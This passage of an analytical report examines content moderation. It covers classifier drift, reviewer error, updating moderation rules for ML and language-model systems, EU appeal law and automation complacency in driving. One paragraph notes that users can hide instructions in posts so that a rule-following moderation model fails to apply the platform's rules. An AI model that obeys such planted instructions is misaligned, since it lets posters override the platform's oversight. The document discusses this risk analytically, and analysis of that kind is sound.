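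The result for grouping assumes perfect groups, and TikTok's groups clearly weren't perfect. If only 12 of the 20 posts in each affected group belong to the trend, there are about 67 such groups, and reviewers who read one post from each will find about 40 of them. Removing every post in those 40 groups would take down 480 harmful posts and 320 acceptable ones. Reviewers could avoid those 320 mistakes by first reading the other 19 posts in each group, which would take 760 more reviews.

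Evidence from the social network Bluesky also supports using similarity to choose posts for review. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), human annotators reviewed posts that resembled ones Bluesky had already moderated and judged nearly 35% to be unsafe posts the platform had missed. That is far higher than 0.79%, but too low to justify removing every similar post automatically.

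The posts most worth removing are not always the most useful for training. Reviewing the most popular posts may produce 40 near-copies of one joke, when the classifier needs varied examples and ones that are hard for it to classify. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), Markov and colleagues at OpenAI addressed this problem by using active learning to collect examples of rare categories for a moderation classifier.

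### How fast classifiers become outdated

*No Time Like the Present* found that a classifier for newspaper comments could become significantly worse in as little as four months. *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2023) compared random splits of several datasets with splits by date, and found that time mattered more in datasets that covered a long period or were collected using keywords, especially keywords tied to particular events.

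More recent studies show large differences in model performance between years, but these aren't always due to changing language. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. They measured performance with F1, a score that is high only when precision and recall are both high. OpenAI's GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.76 on hateful posts from 2017 and 0.60 on those from 2022.

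However, hateful posts also seem to have become rarer in the test data. One model, FLAN-T5-small, detected no hateful posts in any year, so we can calculate the hateful share from its score on the other posts. That share was about 50% in 2017 and 29% in 2022. When hateful posts are rarer, false alarms make up more of the flagged posts, which lowers F1. Even if GPT-4o's error rates had stayed the same, its F1 would have dropped to about 0.63, a fall roughly four-fifths as large as the reported one.

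Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *ParsHate*, tested models on Persian tweets from 2013 to 2022. One model had learned from tweets posted between 2020 and early 2023, so this mostly tests how well a model handles the past. They trained another on part of the data from every year, and also tried GPT-5 without any extra training. The scores are F1, averaged over hateful and other tweets, on a scale of 0 to 100:

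| Year of test tweets | Trained on 2020–23 | Trained on all years | GPT-5, no extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 57.9 | 64.0 | 59.9 |
| 2015 | 65.2 | 77.3 | 50.6 |
| 2018 | 76.6 | 79.5 | 70.6 |
| 2022 | 88.4 | 90.3 | 90.6 |

The first model scored 30 points lower on tweets from 2013 than on tweets from 2022. Bokaei and colleagues suggest that changes over time could explain the drop, but the model with examples from 2013 still had a gap of 26 points, so most of the difference must have another cause. They also found that the early tweets used a more varied vocabulary, which may have made them harder to classify.

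Labels from the right period still helped, raising the 2015 score by 12 points. But training on only one year's labels gave an average score of 63.5, compared with 79.0 for training on all years together. This suggests that a platform should add new labels to its older ones instead of starting again, unless a change in meaning has made the older ones wrong.

Even models trained on all years had F1 scores below 7 on hateful tweets that avoided open insults. One such tweet asked clerics what colour of rope they preferred, a reference to hanging. Someone who knows the culture can label such a tweet correctly, but the models learned little from the few examples available.

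Xin and colleagues tested more directly whether new labels help a classifier judge later comments. Without an update, their classifier caught 84.5% of toxic comments from 2017, close to the 85% it had been set to catch. After training on 800 selected recent comments, it caught 87.8%. The published accuracy implies that it wrongly flagged about 21% of acceptable comments both before and after the update, so the improvement is real but small.

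The method requires more labelling than the number 800 suggests. It looks for toxic comments that the classifier scored as harmless, so it needs toxicity labels before it can select any. The DynaHate experiment used a labelled pool of 3,000 posts to select examples and set thresholds.

The update raised recall on DynaHate from 71.1% to 85.2%, but the share of acceptable posts wrongly flagged appears to have risen from about 63% to 71%. A platform could hardly use such a classifier to remove posts automatically.

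Xin and colleagues also report higher recall on the 2017 comments with selected examples than with random ones (87.8% against 85.0%). But the published results imply that half the test comments were toxic for one figure and a third for the other. The two figures may come from different test sets, which makes the comparison unreliable.

Retraining a classifier may help only briefly. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) tracked a classifier for online forum activity, a task related to content moderation, over 52 weeks. Its score was the chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. Retraining every 13 weeks raised the score to about 0.80 each time, but it was generally between 0.65 and 0.70 over the year, so most of each gain had evidently disappeared before the next retraining.

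### YouTube with fewer reviewers

In spring 2020, COVID-19 kept many of YouTube's reviewers from their usual work. The company could either remove only what the remaining reviewers could check or let software remove more videos by itself. It chose the second option, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). Software began to remove many videos that would normally have gone to a reviewer.

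| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Appeals that led to reinstatement | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated, calculated from the rows above | About 41,000 | About 163,000 |

The removal figures come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* and the appeal figures from MyJoyOnline. Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* reports 6.1 million removals for the first quarter, but 5.6 million is more consistent with YouTube's statement that removals more than doubled.

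Reinstatements roughly quadrupled while removals doubled, so the share of removals that YouTube later reversed rose from about 0.7% to 1.4%. The real error rate was probably higher, because creators appealed fewer than 3% of removals. Creators also had less reason to appeal, because YouTube didn't issue a "strike" (a penalty against the creator's account) for most videos it removed without human review.

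YouTube says that in a normal quarter, its reviewers clear millions of videos that software has flagged. They would presumably have cleared some of the videos removed that spring. The company expected this and accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

These figures don't isolate the value of reviewers, because the pandemic also changed what people uploaded and YouTube deliberately made its software stricter in some areas. They still show what a platform loses when it replaces a human check with automatic removal, and they are available only because users could still appeal.

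Instagram lost appeals as a source of evidence in the second quarter of 2020. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, reports that users appealed about 8,100 removals for alleged terrorist content in the first quarter. In the second quarter, Instagram removed more than 380,000 such posts and recorded no appeals.

### Who reviews posts in 2026

Software now makes most moderation decisions on the largest platforms. *Trading nuance for scale?* examined 439 million decisions that eight of these platforms reported under the EU's Digital Services Act and found that the vast majority were automated. According to the European Commission, the reports have become easier to compare since February 2026, when companies published the first ones in a common format.

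TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Software acted on 93.8% of the violating content without prior human review, and TikTok says 97.6% of those decisions later proved accurate. If that rate applies to all the automated removals, about 2.5 million were wrong. The accuracy figure doesn't cover harmful posts that the software left up, which are the main danger with a new trend. Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok continues to add users in EU*, reports that the company's moderation staff has shrunk significantly since 2024.

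Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI for enforcement over the next few years, especially against severe violations such as scams. By June, language models had taken over about half of the review requests that people used to handle, according to a Financial Times report summarised in 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) says Meta aimed to raise that share above 90% for certain formats by the end of the year.

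In the earlier example, a language model can help reviewers find more of the harmful posts. Suppose it reads all 100,790 flagged posts, keeps 90% of the harmful ones and clears 95% of the rest. That leaves about 5,720 posts, of which 12.6% are harmful. Reviewers who read 5,000 of them would find about 630 harmful posts instead of 40. Even if the model recognised only a fifth of the harmful posts and still cleared 95% of the rest, reviewers would find about 155.

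This benefit depends on keeping the reviewers. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises a Guardian report in which Meta employees described "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff. They said the AI struggled with nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Meta replied that in its latest tests, its newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations.

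Both accounts could be true, because a good average can hide failures on difficult cases, as with Waymo's crash figures. Separate results for new trends and for each language would help to check this, but Meta has not published either.

People still usually handle appeals at Meta, according to 凤凰网科技. These reviewers can correct wrongful removals. But a harmful trend that the AI classifies as harmless produces no such appeals, so Meta also needs people to review user reports, fast-growing groups and random samples.

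## Content moderation: changing the rules and updating the system

Once reviewers have confirmed a new trend, the platform has to decide whether its content rules cover it. If they do, reviewers and software only need examples. If the rules are unclear, someone has to reword them. Sometimes there is no rule, as with the TikTok videos of food in human form, and the platform has to decide whether to allow such posts.

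A small trial can show which of these applies. Several reviewers judge the same posts, and staff compare their answers with one another and with those of specialists in the rules. Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, measure agreement between reviewers with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of posts on which two reviewers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Two reviewers who each flag 5% of posts would agree on 90.5% of all posts by chance. If they actually agree on 92%, κ is only 0.16.

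Tian and colleagues treat a low kappa as a sign that the rule is ambiguous or the training has failed. If reviewers agree with one another but not with the specialists, the reviewers have probably all misunderstood the rule in the same way and need better training. If everyone agrees that the rules allow the posts, but the specialists consider the posts harmful, the platform probably needs a new rule.

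Low agreement can also reflect a real difference of opinion. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) found that members of targeted communities disagree about the use of slurs their communities have reclaimed. Clearer wording won't settle this, so the platform has to choose whose interpretation to apply.

### Why old labels become wrong

A rule change is concept drift that the platform causes itself, so the platform knows exactly when it happens, which it doesn't when slang changes. But the platform still has a large store of labels from before the change.

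Suppose a platform has 100,000 labelled ads, and 2,000 of them break a new rule but are labelled "acceptable". Staff add 500 new examples labelled "violation". Of the 2,500 ads that break the new rule, 80% have the wrong label, so a classifier that fits the data well will give a typical one only a 20% chance of being a violation. With a million old ads, there would be 20,000 wrong labels against the same 500 correct ones, and the estimate would fall to 2.4%. Adding more ads labelled under the old rules therefore makes the classifier worse at applying the new one.

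Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, measured this on ads at the Chinese company Tencent. The new rules covered matters such as ads that exploit parents' anxiety about school or people's anxiety about their looks. All the results below come from the same small model, Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Training | Violations of all earlier rules caught | Violations of the new rules caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 54.1% |
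| Old labels only | 85.8% | 44.3% |
| New labels only | 43.2% | 74.8% |
| New labels with some old ones mixed in | 78.5% | 73.3% |
| ARGUS, which corrects old labels | 84.1% | 83.6% |

Training on the old labels left the model worse at applying the new rules than no training did. Training only on the new labels made it forget many of the earlier rules, as can happen when engineers retrain a driving model on a narrow set of scenes. Mixing in old data reduced the forgetting, but it also brings back some labels that are wrong under the new rules.

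A system can also fail to detect that its labels are out of date. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) simulated an abrupt reversal of the right answers while the inputs stayed the same. A method that relied on all past labels kept its old choice and requested no new labels, and its accuracy fell from 72% to 23%. Giving old labels less weight brought accuracy back to 68%. Moderation data is messier than this simulation, but a platform that changes its own rules knows which labels may be out of date.

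### Retraining a classifier

To retrain a classifier, staff label examples under the new rule, correct the old labels it affects, then train and test the model. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (Ahmed, Qin and Huang, 2026) says this typically takes weeks for systems that handle images and video.

Correcting the old labels can take people a lot of time, so Ji and colleagues use AI models for most of the work. In one example, an ad promises to teach six years of elementary mathematics in 15 days. One model generates arguments that the ad breaks the new rule, and another generates arguments that it doesn't. A third then looks up the rule and some expert-labelled examples, and decides. In a live trial on a small share of Tencent's traffic, the rate of violations that got through fell from 1.42% to 0.92%, and the share of ads that needed no human review rose from 68.5% to 76.2%.

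The deciding model may misapply the new rule and repeat the mistake in thousands of labels, so experts should check a sample of the corrected labels before anyone trains a model on them.

A cheaper option is to leave the classifier alone and train a small add-on that corrects its decisions. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tested this on conversations with chatbots. The add-on helped two classifiers catch violations of a rule they had never learned nearly as often as violations of familiar rules. Training the add-on still requires examples labeled under the new rules.

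### Giving a language model the written rules

A language model can instead receive the rules together with each post, so staff can update the system by editing the rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented two open models that work this way. Each takes a set of rules and some content, and returns a decision with its reasoning. OpenAI had trained an internal version by rewarding it for matching experts' judgments.

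Editing a rule takes minutes, but working out the wording and testing it take longer. The large model that applies the rule is also slow and expensive to run, so OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select what it examines. Even so, this kind of checking has used up to 16% of all computing in some of OpenAI's launches. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate than the large model.

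*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* compared newer models with human judgments on about 1,000 random Bluesky posts. The published recall figures fit a total of 24 unsafe posts, which allows us to turn the scores back into counts:

| System | Unsafe posts caught, out of 24 | Acceptable posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own moderation | 3 | 0 |
| Gemma 4, an open model, with the written rules | 16 | 22 |
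| Gemini 3.5 with the written rules | 16 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.5 with examples of past decisions | 16 | 14 |
| Shieldstral with the written rules | 23 | Over 300 |

Shieldstral is a 2026 safety model trained to apply whatever rules it receives, yet it flagged about a third of all posts. General models did better, particularly when they received detailed enforcement instructions as well as definitions. Those instructions roughly halved the share of posts they flagged. Because there were only 24 unsafe posts, small differences between the systems mean little.

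That study did not change the rules partway through, so it can't show whether the models would have followed edited rules. Other tests suggest that some wouldn't. *LPG* (2026) removed the one rule that each violating example broke, which should have changed the verdict to "safe". The general model Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised moderation model, did so in only 36%.

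*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) then tested the LPG researchers' model. The model cited the right rule 91% to 95% of the time, but replacing that rule with one that permitted the same content changed the verdict in only 7.1% of cases. A correct citation is therefore poor evidence that a model has applied the rule.

Training can reduce this problem. *SingGuard* (2026) trained a model on the same content under different rules, recalculating the correct label each time. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) uses a similar idea for testing. It shows a model one image under two rules that require opposite decisions and gives credit only if both answers are right.

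Even when a model responds to new wording, it may just become more lenient overall. In *Policy Over Purpose*, researchers told the moderation model ShieldGemma that reclaimed slurs did not break the rules. Its average estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The score for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but so did the risk of missing real abuse. The study covered 300 posts and fairly old models, and current ones may do better.

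### Retrieving past decided cases

The third method stores decisions instead of rules. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, describe CaseLaw, a system from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, also known as RedNote. It judges a post as follows:

1. A model called NoteCap turns the post into a structured description, which includes the riskiest original phrases, the main claim and the topic.
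2. Software converts the description into an embedding and finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000.
3. Each case votes for its own label, provided that it is similar enough to the new post. Cases in which the risk is only implied must be a closer match.
4. The label with the most votes wins. If no case is similar enough, the post goes to a person.

When a rule changes, moderators search the library for affected cases, by keyword and by similarity to a few examples, and relabel them without retraining any model.

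Lu and colleagues tested this on 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, which 20 expert moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. They then simulated a rule change with four exemptions, including one for posts that describe a single real person without generalising to all men or all women. The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts.

| System | Average recall before the change | Average recall after |
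|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Class-RAG, a trained model that also retrieves cases | 78.6% | 66.1% |
| Fine-tuned model | 76.6% | 65.6% |

CaseLaw clearly handled the change, but its advantage over the fine-tuned model may be misleading. Lu and colleagues don't say whether they retrained that model on the new labels. If a model gets 76.6% of the old labels right and a fifth of the labels change, we would expect it to get roughly 61% to 66% right without retraining. The reported 65.6% is within that range, so Lu and colleagues may have compared the updated CaseLaw with a model they hadn't retrained.

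Relabeling is substantial but manageable work. If a rule change affects a fifth of the library, moderators have to relabel 8,000 cases. At one minute each, this takes 133 hours, or less than a working day for 20 people. Finding the cases takes additional time.

Finding the affected cases is the weak point. If moderators miss one in five at random, and all 16 retrieved cases should have the new label, a majority will still have it 99.3% of the time. But if the search misses every post that uses a certain slang term, all the cases retrieved for a new post containing that term may still have the old label. The experiment probably didn't test this, because the researchers already had the revised label for every post.

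A new kind of content also has few precedents. CaseLaw's F1 was 64.0 with 1,000 cases in its library and 83.8 with 40,000. The choice of examples also matters. In the Bluesky study, models did much worse when given the most similar past violations than when given typical ones, because they flagged too many posts. Nearly all the examples they received were violations, whereas CaseLaw's library also contains similar posts that moderators had judged safe.

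### Separating description from judgment

The fourth method divides the work between two models. One describes the content in words, and the other reads only the description and applies the rule. After a rule change, engineers should need to update only the second model.

Ahmed and colleagues built such a system at Meta to detect ads that lead to a page with a different offer. One model summarises the ad and the page, and the other decides whether they match. They trained it on about 120,000 ads, mostly labelled by a larger AI model, and tested it on about 2,000 with labels that experts had corrected. The scores are F1 for recognising legitimate ads:

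| System | F1 |
|---|---|
| One model with the rule in its instructions, untrained | 64.1 |
| Separate description and judgment, both untrained | 64.9 |
| Separate, with only the judging model trained | 74.2 |
| One model trained on the whole task | 75.3 |
| Separate, with both models trained in turn for three rounds | 79.3 |
| The same, without any real violating ads in training | 78.2 |

The two-model system did slightly worse than a single trained model when only its judging model was trained, which is the quick update the method is meant to allow. It did better only after the describing model had also learned to mention the details this particular rule required. A different rule might depend on details that the descriptions now leave out, and engineers would then have to retrain both models. The study didn't test a rule change, so we don't know how often this would happen.

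The result in the last row is the most useful for a new rule. The researchers had an AI model write descriptions of made-up violations based on legitimate ads, and these worked nearly as well as real ones. A platform could therefore train a first version before collecting any real violations, although the variety of the made-up examples will be limited by how the model interprets the rule.

Written descriptions also let a reviewer check whether an error came from the description or the judgment. The model that writes the descriptions should keep some of the original words. On a sample of 2,000 posts, CaseLaw's precision for unsafe posts was 87.7% with NoteCap's descriptions and 74.0% with ordinary summaries.

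The times in this comparison are rough estimates:

| Method | Time to update | Main human work | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain a classifier | Weeks | Labelling new examples and correcting old labels | Old labels contradict the new rule |
| Give a model the written rules | Hours, plus testing | Wording the rule and checking its effect | The verdict barely depends on the new wording |
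| Retrieve past cases | Days | Finding and relabelling affected cases | Nobody relabels a whole group of similar cases |
| Separate description and judgment | Days, or weeks if both models need training | Labelling, and checking what the descriptions omit | The description leaves out the decisive detail |

A platform can combine these methods. For example, it might start with written rules on the first day while reviewers collect and label cases to train a faster classifier.

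### Relabelling the test set first

Whichever method a platform uses, it needs a test that reflects the new rule. Pinterest keeps a test set labelled by experts. When a rule changes, the experts relabel it under the new wording, and staff compare the old and new labels. This shows which kinds of content change from allowed to forbidden, or the reverse, before anyone updates the software. Pinterest then retests its reviewers and AI models using only the new labels.

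For adult content, Tian and colleagues report how each option compares with a single non-expert reviewer, in percentage points:

| Who decides | Accuracy | Share of violations caught | Share of acceptable items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three reviewers | +3.6 | +4.0 | −2.8 |
| GPT-5 with balanced instructions | +0.9 | +13.5 | +16.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with balanced instructions | −6.9 | +22.5 | +47.7 |

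The models are no longer current, but the figures also suggest that reviewers often missed the same violations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model for catching violations, caught 22.6 percentage points more than a single reviewer, so one reviewer can have caught at most 77.4%. At that rate, if reviewers made independent mistakes, a majority of three would catch 3 × 0.774² − 2 × 0.774³ = 87.0%, an improvement of 9.6 points. The actual improvement was 4.0 points. If reviewers did tend to miss the same violations, adding more reviewers with the same training would help less than making the rule clearer.

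Tian and colleagues argue that the overall score on the new labels is enough to show whether a system has become worse at applying the unchanged rules. That seems too optimistic, because an improvement on the new rule could hide a decline on the unchanged ones. It is safer to report the scores for changed and unchanged items separately.

### Whether written rules are enough

*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) argues against handing moderation to a model that follows written rules, partly on technical grounds. The developer's instructions to the model outrank the platform's, and users can hide instructions in a post, so the model may not always follow the rules in the platform's prompt.

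Neumann and colleagues mainly argue that communities settle what a rule means by applying it and debating the results. Moderators discuss hard cases, users appeal decisions, and the shared understanding changes. A prompt records that understanding at one stage, in wording chosen for a machine. If the model then makes the decisions, volunteer moderators lose practice and stop noticing when the community's norms have changed. People may even rewrite the rules to suit what the model can apply. Neumann and colleagues also argue that a model cannot take responsibility for a decision, so it should only assist people.

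A community can keep deciding what its rules mean while a model applies them to ordinary posts. People don't deliberate over most posts today. Bluesky's existing system, which combines software and human moderators, caught only three of the 24 unsafe posts in the random sample. Even a carefully debated rule has little effect on posts that nobody checks. Written rules are also easier to inspect and correct than a classifier's weights. *Policy Over Purpose* found that only the systems with rules in their prompts could be adjusted.

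This reply works for posts on which informed people would agree, but it is much weaker for the rest. Two of the Bluesky researchers independently judged which of two models had made the better decision on posts where the models disagreed. The researchers' agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.27, compared with 0.81 for the original labels. People need to discuss such posts, and looking for disagreement between models is an easy way to find some of them. It won't find posts that both models misjudge in the same way, so people still need appeals and random samples.

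Neumann and colleagues are therefore right that a prompt can't replace deliberation. But their conclusion that models should only assist human decisions goes further than their argument supports, at least when the violation is clear, as with spam, and users can appeal the decision.

### One rule change, from wording to appeals

Suppose a platform bans racial slurs, and users start writing "googles" instead, as they did in 2016. Reviewers disagree about whether an ordinary company name counts as a slur, so the platform needs to word its rule more clearly.

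Staff reword the rule to cover otherwise harmless words used in place of a slur, and to exempt posts that report on or discuss this coded language. Several reviewers then test the draft on 100 posts. If they disagree about jokes or quotations, staff add examples to the rule and repeat the test.

To relabel its test set of 2,000 posts, the platform runs a keyword search, which finds 300 that mention the companies in the code. Experts review these and decide that 60 are now violations. They also check 200 of the other 1,700 at random. If none of the 200 needs a new label, the limit of 3/n from the random audits gives a rate of at most 1.5% for the 1,700 posts, so up to about 25 affected posts could remain. At one minute per post, checking all 500 takes the experts just over eight hours.

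**Testing.** Staff check the 60 posts affected by the new wording separately, because a system that ignored the change could still score 97% on the whole set. They run these posts under both the old and the new wording. A model that flags all 60 both times has learned to flag the word rather than follow the rule. Staff also test the model on ordinary complaints about Google and news reports about the campaign.

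**Release.** The new version first runs in the background for a day, and reviewers read a sample of the posts on which its decisions differ from the old version's. The platform then announces the change and switches over. It could remove earlier posts that break the new rule without penalising their authors. It also records which version of the rule applied to each decision. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes how Pinterest relabels older samples after such changes. Without relabelling, the measured prevalence of hate speech would jump on the day of the release even if users had not changed their behaviour.

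**Appeals.** In the first week, the software removes 1,000 posts under the new wording. Users appeal 30 removals, and reviewers reinstate 12 posts, nine of which were discussing the code. If the reviewers readily agreed that the exemption covered all nine, the model is failing to apply it, but if they argued about them, the wording is still unclear. Staff use the 12 posts as new cases or training examples and collect separate posts for the test set. They also review some of the 970 removals that nobody appealed, since some users may not have appealed even when their posts were wrongly removed.

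The whole process might take a week, by which time a four-day campaign would be over. Until the new version is ready, reviewers have to handle the worst posts by hand.

### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to involve people in handling appeals. Under Article 20, platforms must let users complain for free for at least six months after removing a post, limiting its visibility or suspending an account. People who reported a post as illegal can also complain if the platform leaves it up, so complaints can reveal missed violations as well as wrongful removals. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, which can't be fully automated. Most small companies are exempt.

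The law does not require a person to take part in the original removal, though the platform must tell the user if it used automated means. Article 20 also does not specify how much the supervising staff must do. A reviewer who accepts a model's recommendation after two seconds might satisfy the wording but would give users little protection.

A large company could afford a proper check. If users appealed 3% of TikTok's 112 million EU removals from the second half of 2025, roughly the rate on YouTube in spring 2020, TikTok would have 3.4 million appeals to review. That would take about 60 people working full time for the half-year at one minute per appeal, or about 300 at five minutes.

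## Checking the people who give the feedback

Reviewers' verdicts have an error rate, like any other measurement. Suppose a moderation queue holds 10,000 posts, of which 200 (2%) are harmful, and a reviewer judges both harmful and acceptable posts correctly 95% of the time. The reviewer marks 190 harmful posts and 490 of the 9,800 acceptable ones as harmful. Only 28% of the 680 marked posts are actually harmful. If a classifier were trained on these labels, most of its examples of harm would be acceptable posts.

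Having three people judge each post helps a lot if they make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 0.993

| Method | Reviews needed | Harmful posts marked, out of 200 | Acceptable posts wrongly marked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10,000 | 190 | 490 | 28% |
| Majority of three on every post | 30,000 | 199 | 71 | 74% |
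| A second reviewer checks only the marked posts, and both must agree | 10,680 | 181 | 25 | 88% |

The method in the last row gives the cleanest labels for only 7% more work than a single reviewer, but it misses about 20 harmful posts. That is acceptable for spam, but for threats of violence the majority vote is probably worth the extra work because it misses only one or two.

### Why three opinions can be worth little more than one

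Reviewers often make the same mistake for the same reason. They may have learned a rule from the same faulty training material, or all be looking at the same blurred image. Suppose shared causes account for three of each reviewer's five percentage points of error, so that all three reviewers are wrong together on 3% of posts. The majority is then right only 96.9% of the time, and its precision falls from 74% to 39%. Pinterest's reviewers seem to have had this problem, since a majority of three caught far fewer extra violations than it would have if their mistakes had been independent.

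A misleading question can lead several people to the same wrong answer. A remote agent gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus after receiving a question that combined two facts, and two more agents could have misread it the same way. A second opinion is more useful if the second person gets a differently worded question, another camera view or the rest of the conversation.

### Finding out why a reviewer was wrong

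An error rate doesn't show what to fix. Different causes of error call for different checks:

| Cause | Typical sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The reviewer would answer differently on a second look | Show the same reviewer the item again some days later |
| Missing context | Several reviewers agree on a wrong answer | Ask somebody who has the full thread or recording, or knows the dialect |
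| Honest disagreement | Reviewers differ and can explain why | Measure agreement and collect reasons |
| Deference to the machine | Answers follow the software's suggestion even when it is wrong | Include hidden test items with wrong suggestions |
| Loss of attention | Accuracy falls during a shift, or answers become unusually fast | Spread hidden test items over the shift and record response times |

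Showing a reviewer the same items twice separates slips from consistent mistakes. If a reviewer slips on a share s of items, two answers to the same item will differ 2s(1 − s) of the time. If a reviewer is wrong on 5% of test items but changes only 2% of answers the second time, slips explain about one percentage point of the errors. The other four points are consistent mistakes, so telling the reviewer to be more careful won't fix them. The calculation only works if the reviewer has forgotten the first answer.

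Hidden test items are posts or clips that experts have already judged and that staff mix into the normal queue. If 2% of items are harmful, 100 randomly chosen ones would include only about two harmful ones, so staff have to add harmful items on purpose. Even with 100 harmful test items, a measured accuracy of 95% has a margin of error of about four points either way. Each harmful test item is also one more that somebody has to look at, which is a reason not to test more than necessary.

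Response times are harder to interpret. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* reports that moderators often have about 10 to 30 seconds per decision. A two-second decision may mean that the moderator has stopped reading, or just that the post was obvious spam. Supervisors can use fast decisions to choose what to recheck, but shouldn't count them as errors.

Agreement scores can also mislead when harmful posts are rare. Two independent reviewers who are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of posts. In the queue with 2% harmful posts, they would agree on 87.3% by chance, so Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.25. On a test set that is half harmful, the same reviewers would score 0.81. A low kappa therefore doesn't prove that a rule is ambiguous, and staff should compare scores only between sets with a similar share of harmful posts.

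### Deference to the machine

Many reviewers see the software's suggestion before they decide. If the software is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who accepts every suggestion without looking will score 95% on ordinary test items. That score matches the careful reviewer's in the first example, but this reviewer's answers add nothing to the software's suggestions.

Test items on which the software's suggestion is wrong would reveal which reviewers always accept it, since those reviewers would fail every one. A platform can also hide the suggestion on a random tenth of items. If reviewers disagree with the software on 8% of the items where they can't see its suggestion, but on only 2% of the others, the suggestion is influencing their answers. Some of that influence may be useful, because the software will sometimes correct a reviewer's slip. Experts would have to judge a sample of the disputed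 items to find out how much of the influence is useful.

### Attention behind the wheel

The best-known case of a supervisor who stopped paying attention is the operator of an Uber test car that hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the system to rely on the operator in such emergencies. The operator was streaming a video on her phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to prevent the crash.

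Uber's decisions had made this more likely. The company filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. About five months earlier, it had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, and that one operator also had to enter notes on a screen. Uber's cars had driven the test route about 50,000 times, so operators had good reason to expect an uneventful trip. The NTSB cites research showing that people get worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer.

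After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. It also installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. This monitoring helps, but more recent evidence shows that people can pass the check without paying proper attention.

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in 2024 in which Fords hit stationary cars at over 70 mph. Partial automation steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road. In Ford's system, a brief glance at the road reset the distraction timer, so a driver could look away repeatedly. The system also couldn't distinguish watching the road from watching a phone held in front of it. One driver was also impaired and speeding, so inattention was not the only cause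 of that crash.

In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested monitoring of this kind in a simulator. Each of the 45 participants made five 25-minute drives. The car warned them if they looked away for more than five seconds at once, or for ten seconds in total within half a minute. For 22 participants, the automation worked perfectly until the last drive. The other 23 had to take over five times per drive, each time after a warning. Near the end of the last drive, the car headed for a construction barrier without slowing down or warning the driver.

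| | Reliable system | System with announced limits |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 22 | 23 |
| Reacted only after passing the speed-limit sign before the barrier | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or crashed | 8 | 4 |
| Crashed | 2 | 1 |

With so few people, the difference in crashes means nothing, but those who had practised taking over reacted significantly faster. Nkusi and colleagues ran the two groups as separate studies, months apart. The group with announced limits also trusted the system less before its first drive, so practice may not explain the whole difference in reaction time. Regular practice at taking over, preferably in a simulator or on a closed course, would still be sensible for safety drivers.

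Field trials show that distraction is common on real roads too. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* followed 29 people for four weeks. In the second half of the trial, they were more likely to be distracted or take their hands off the wheel when using partial automation than when driving manually. According to *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, a summary from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, one of the three groups was distracted more than 30% of the time while using the system. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy cited related research in which drivers learned the sequence of warnings and used the time between them to do other things.

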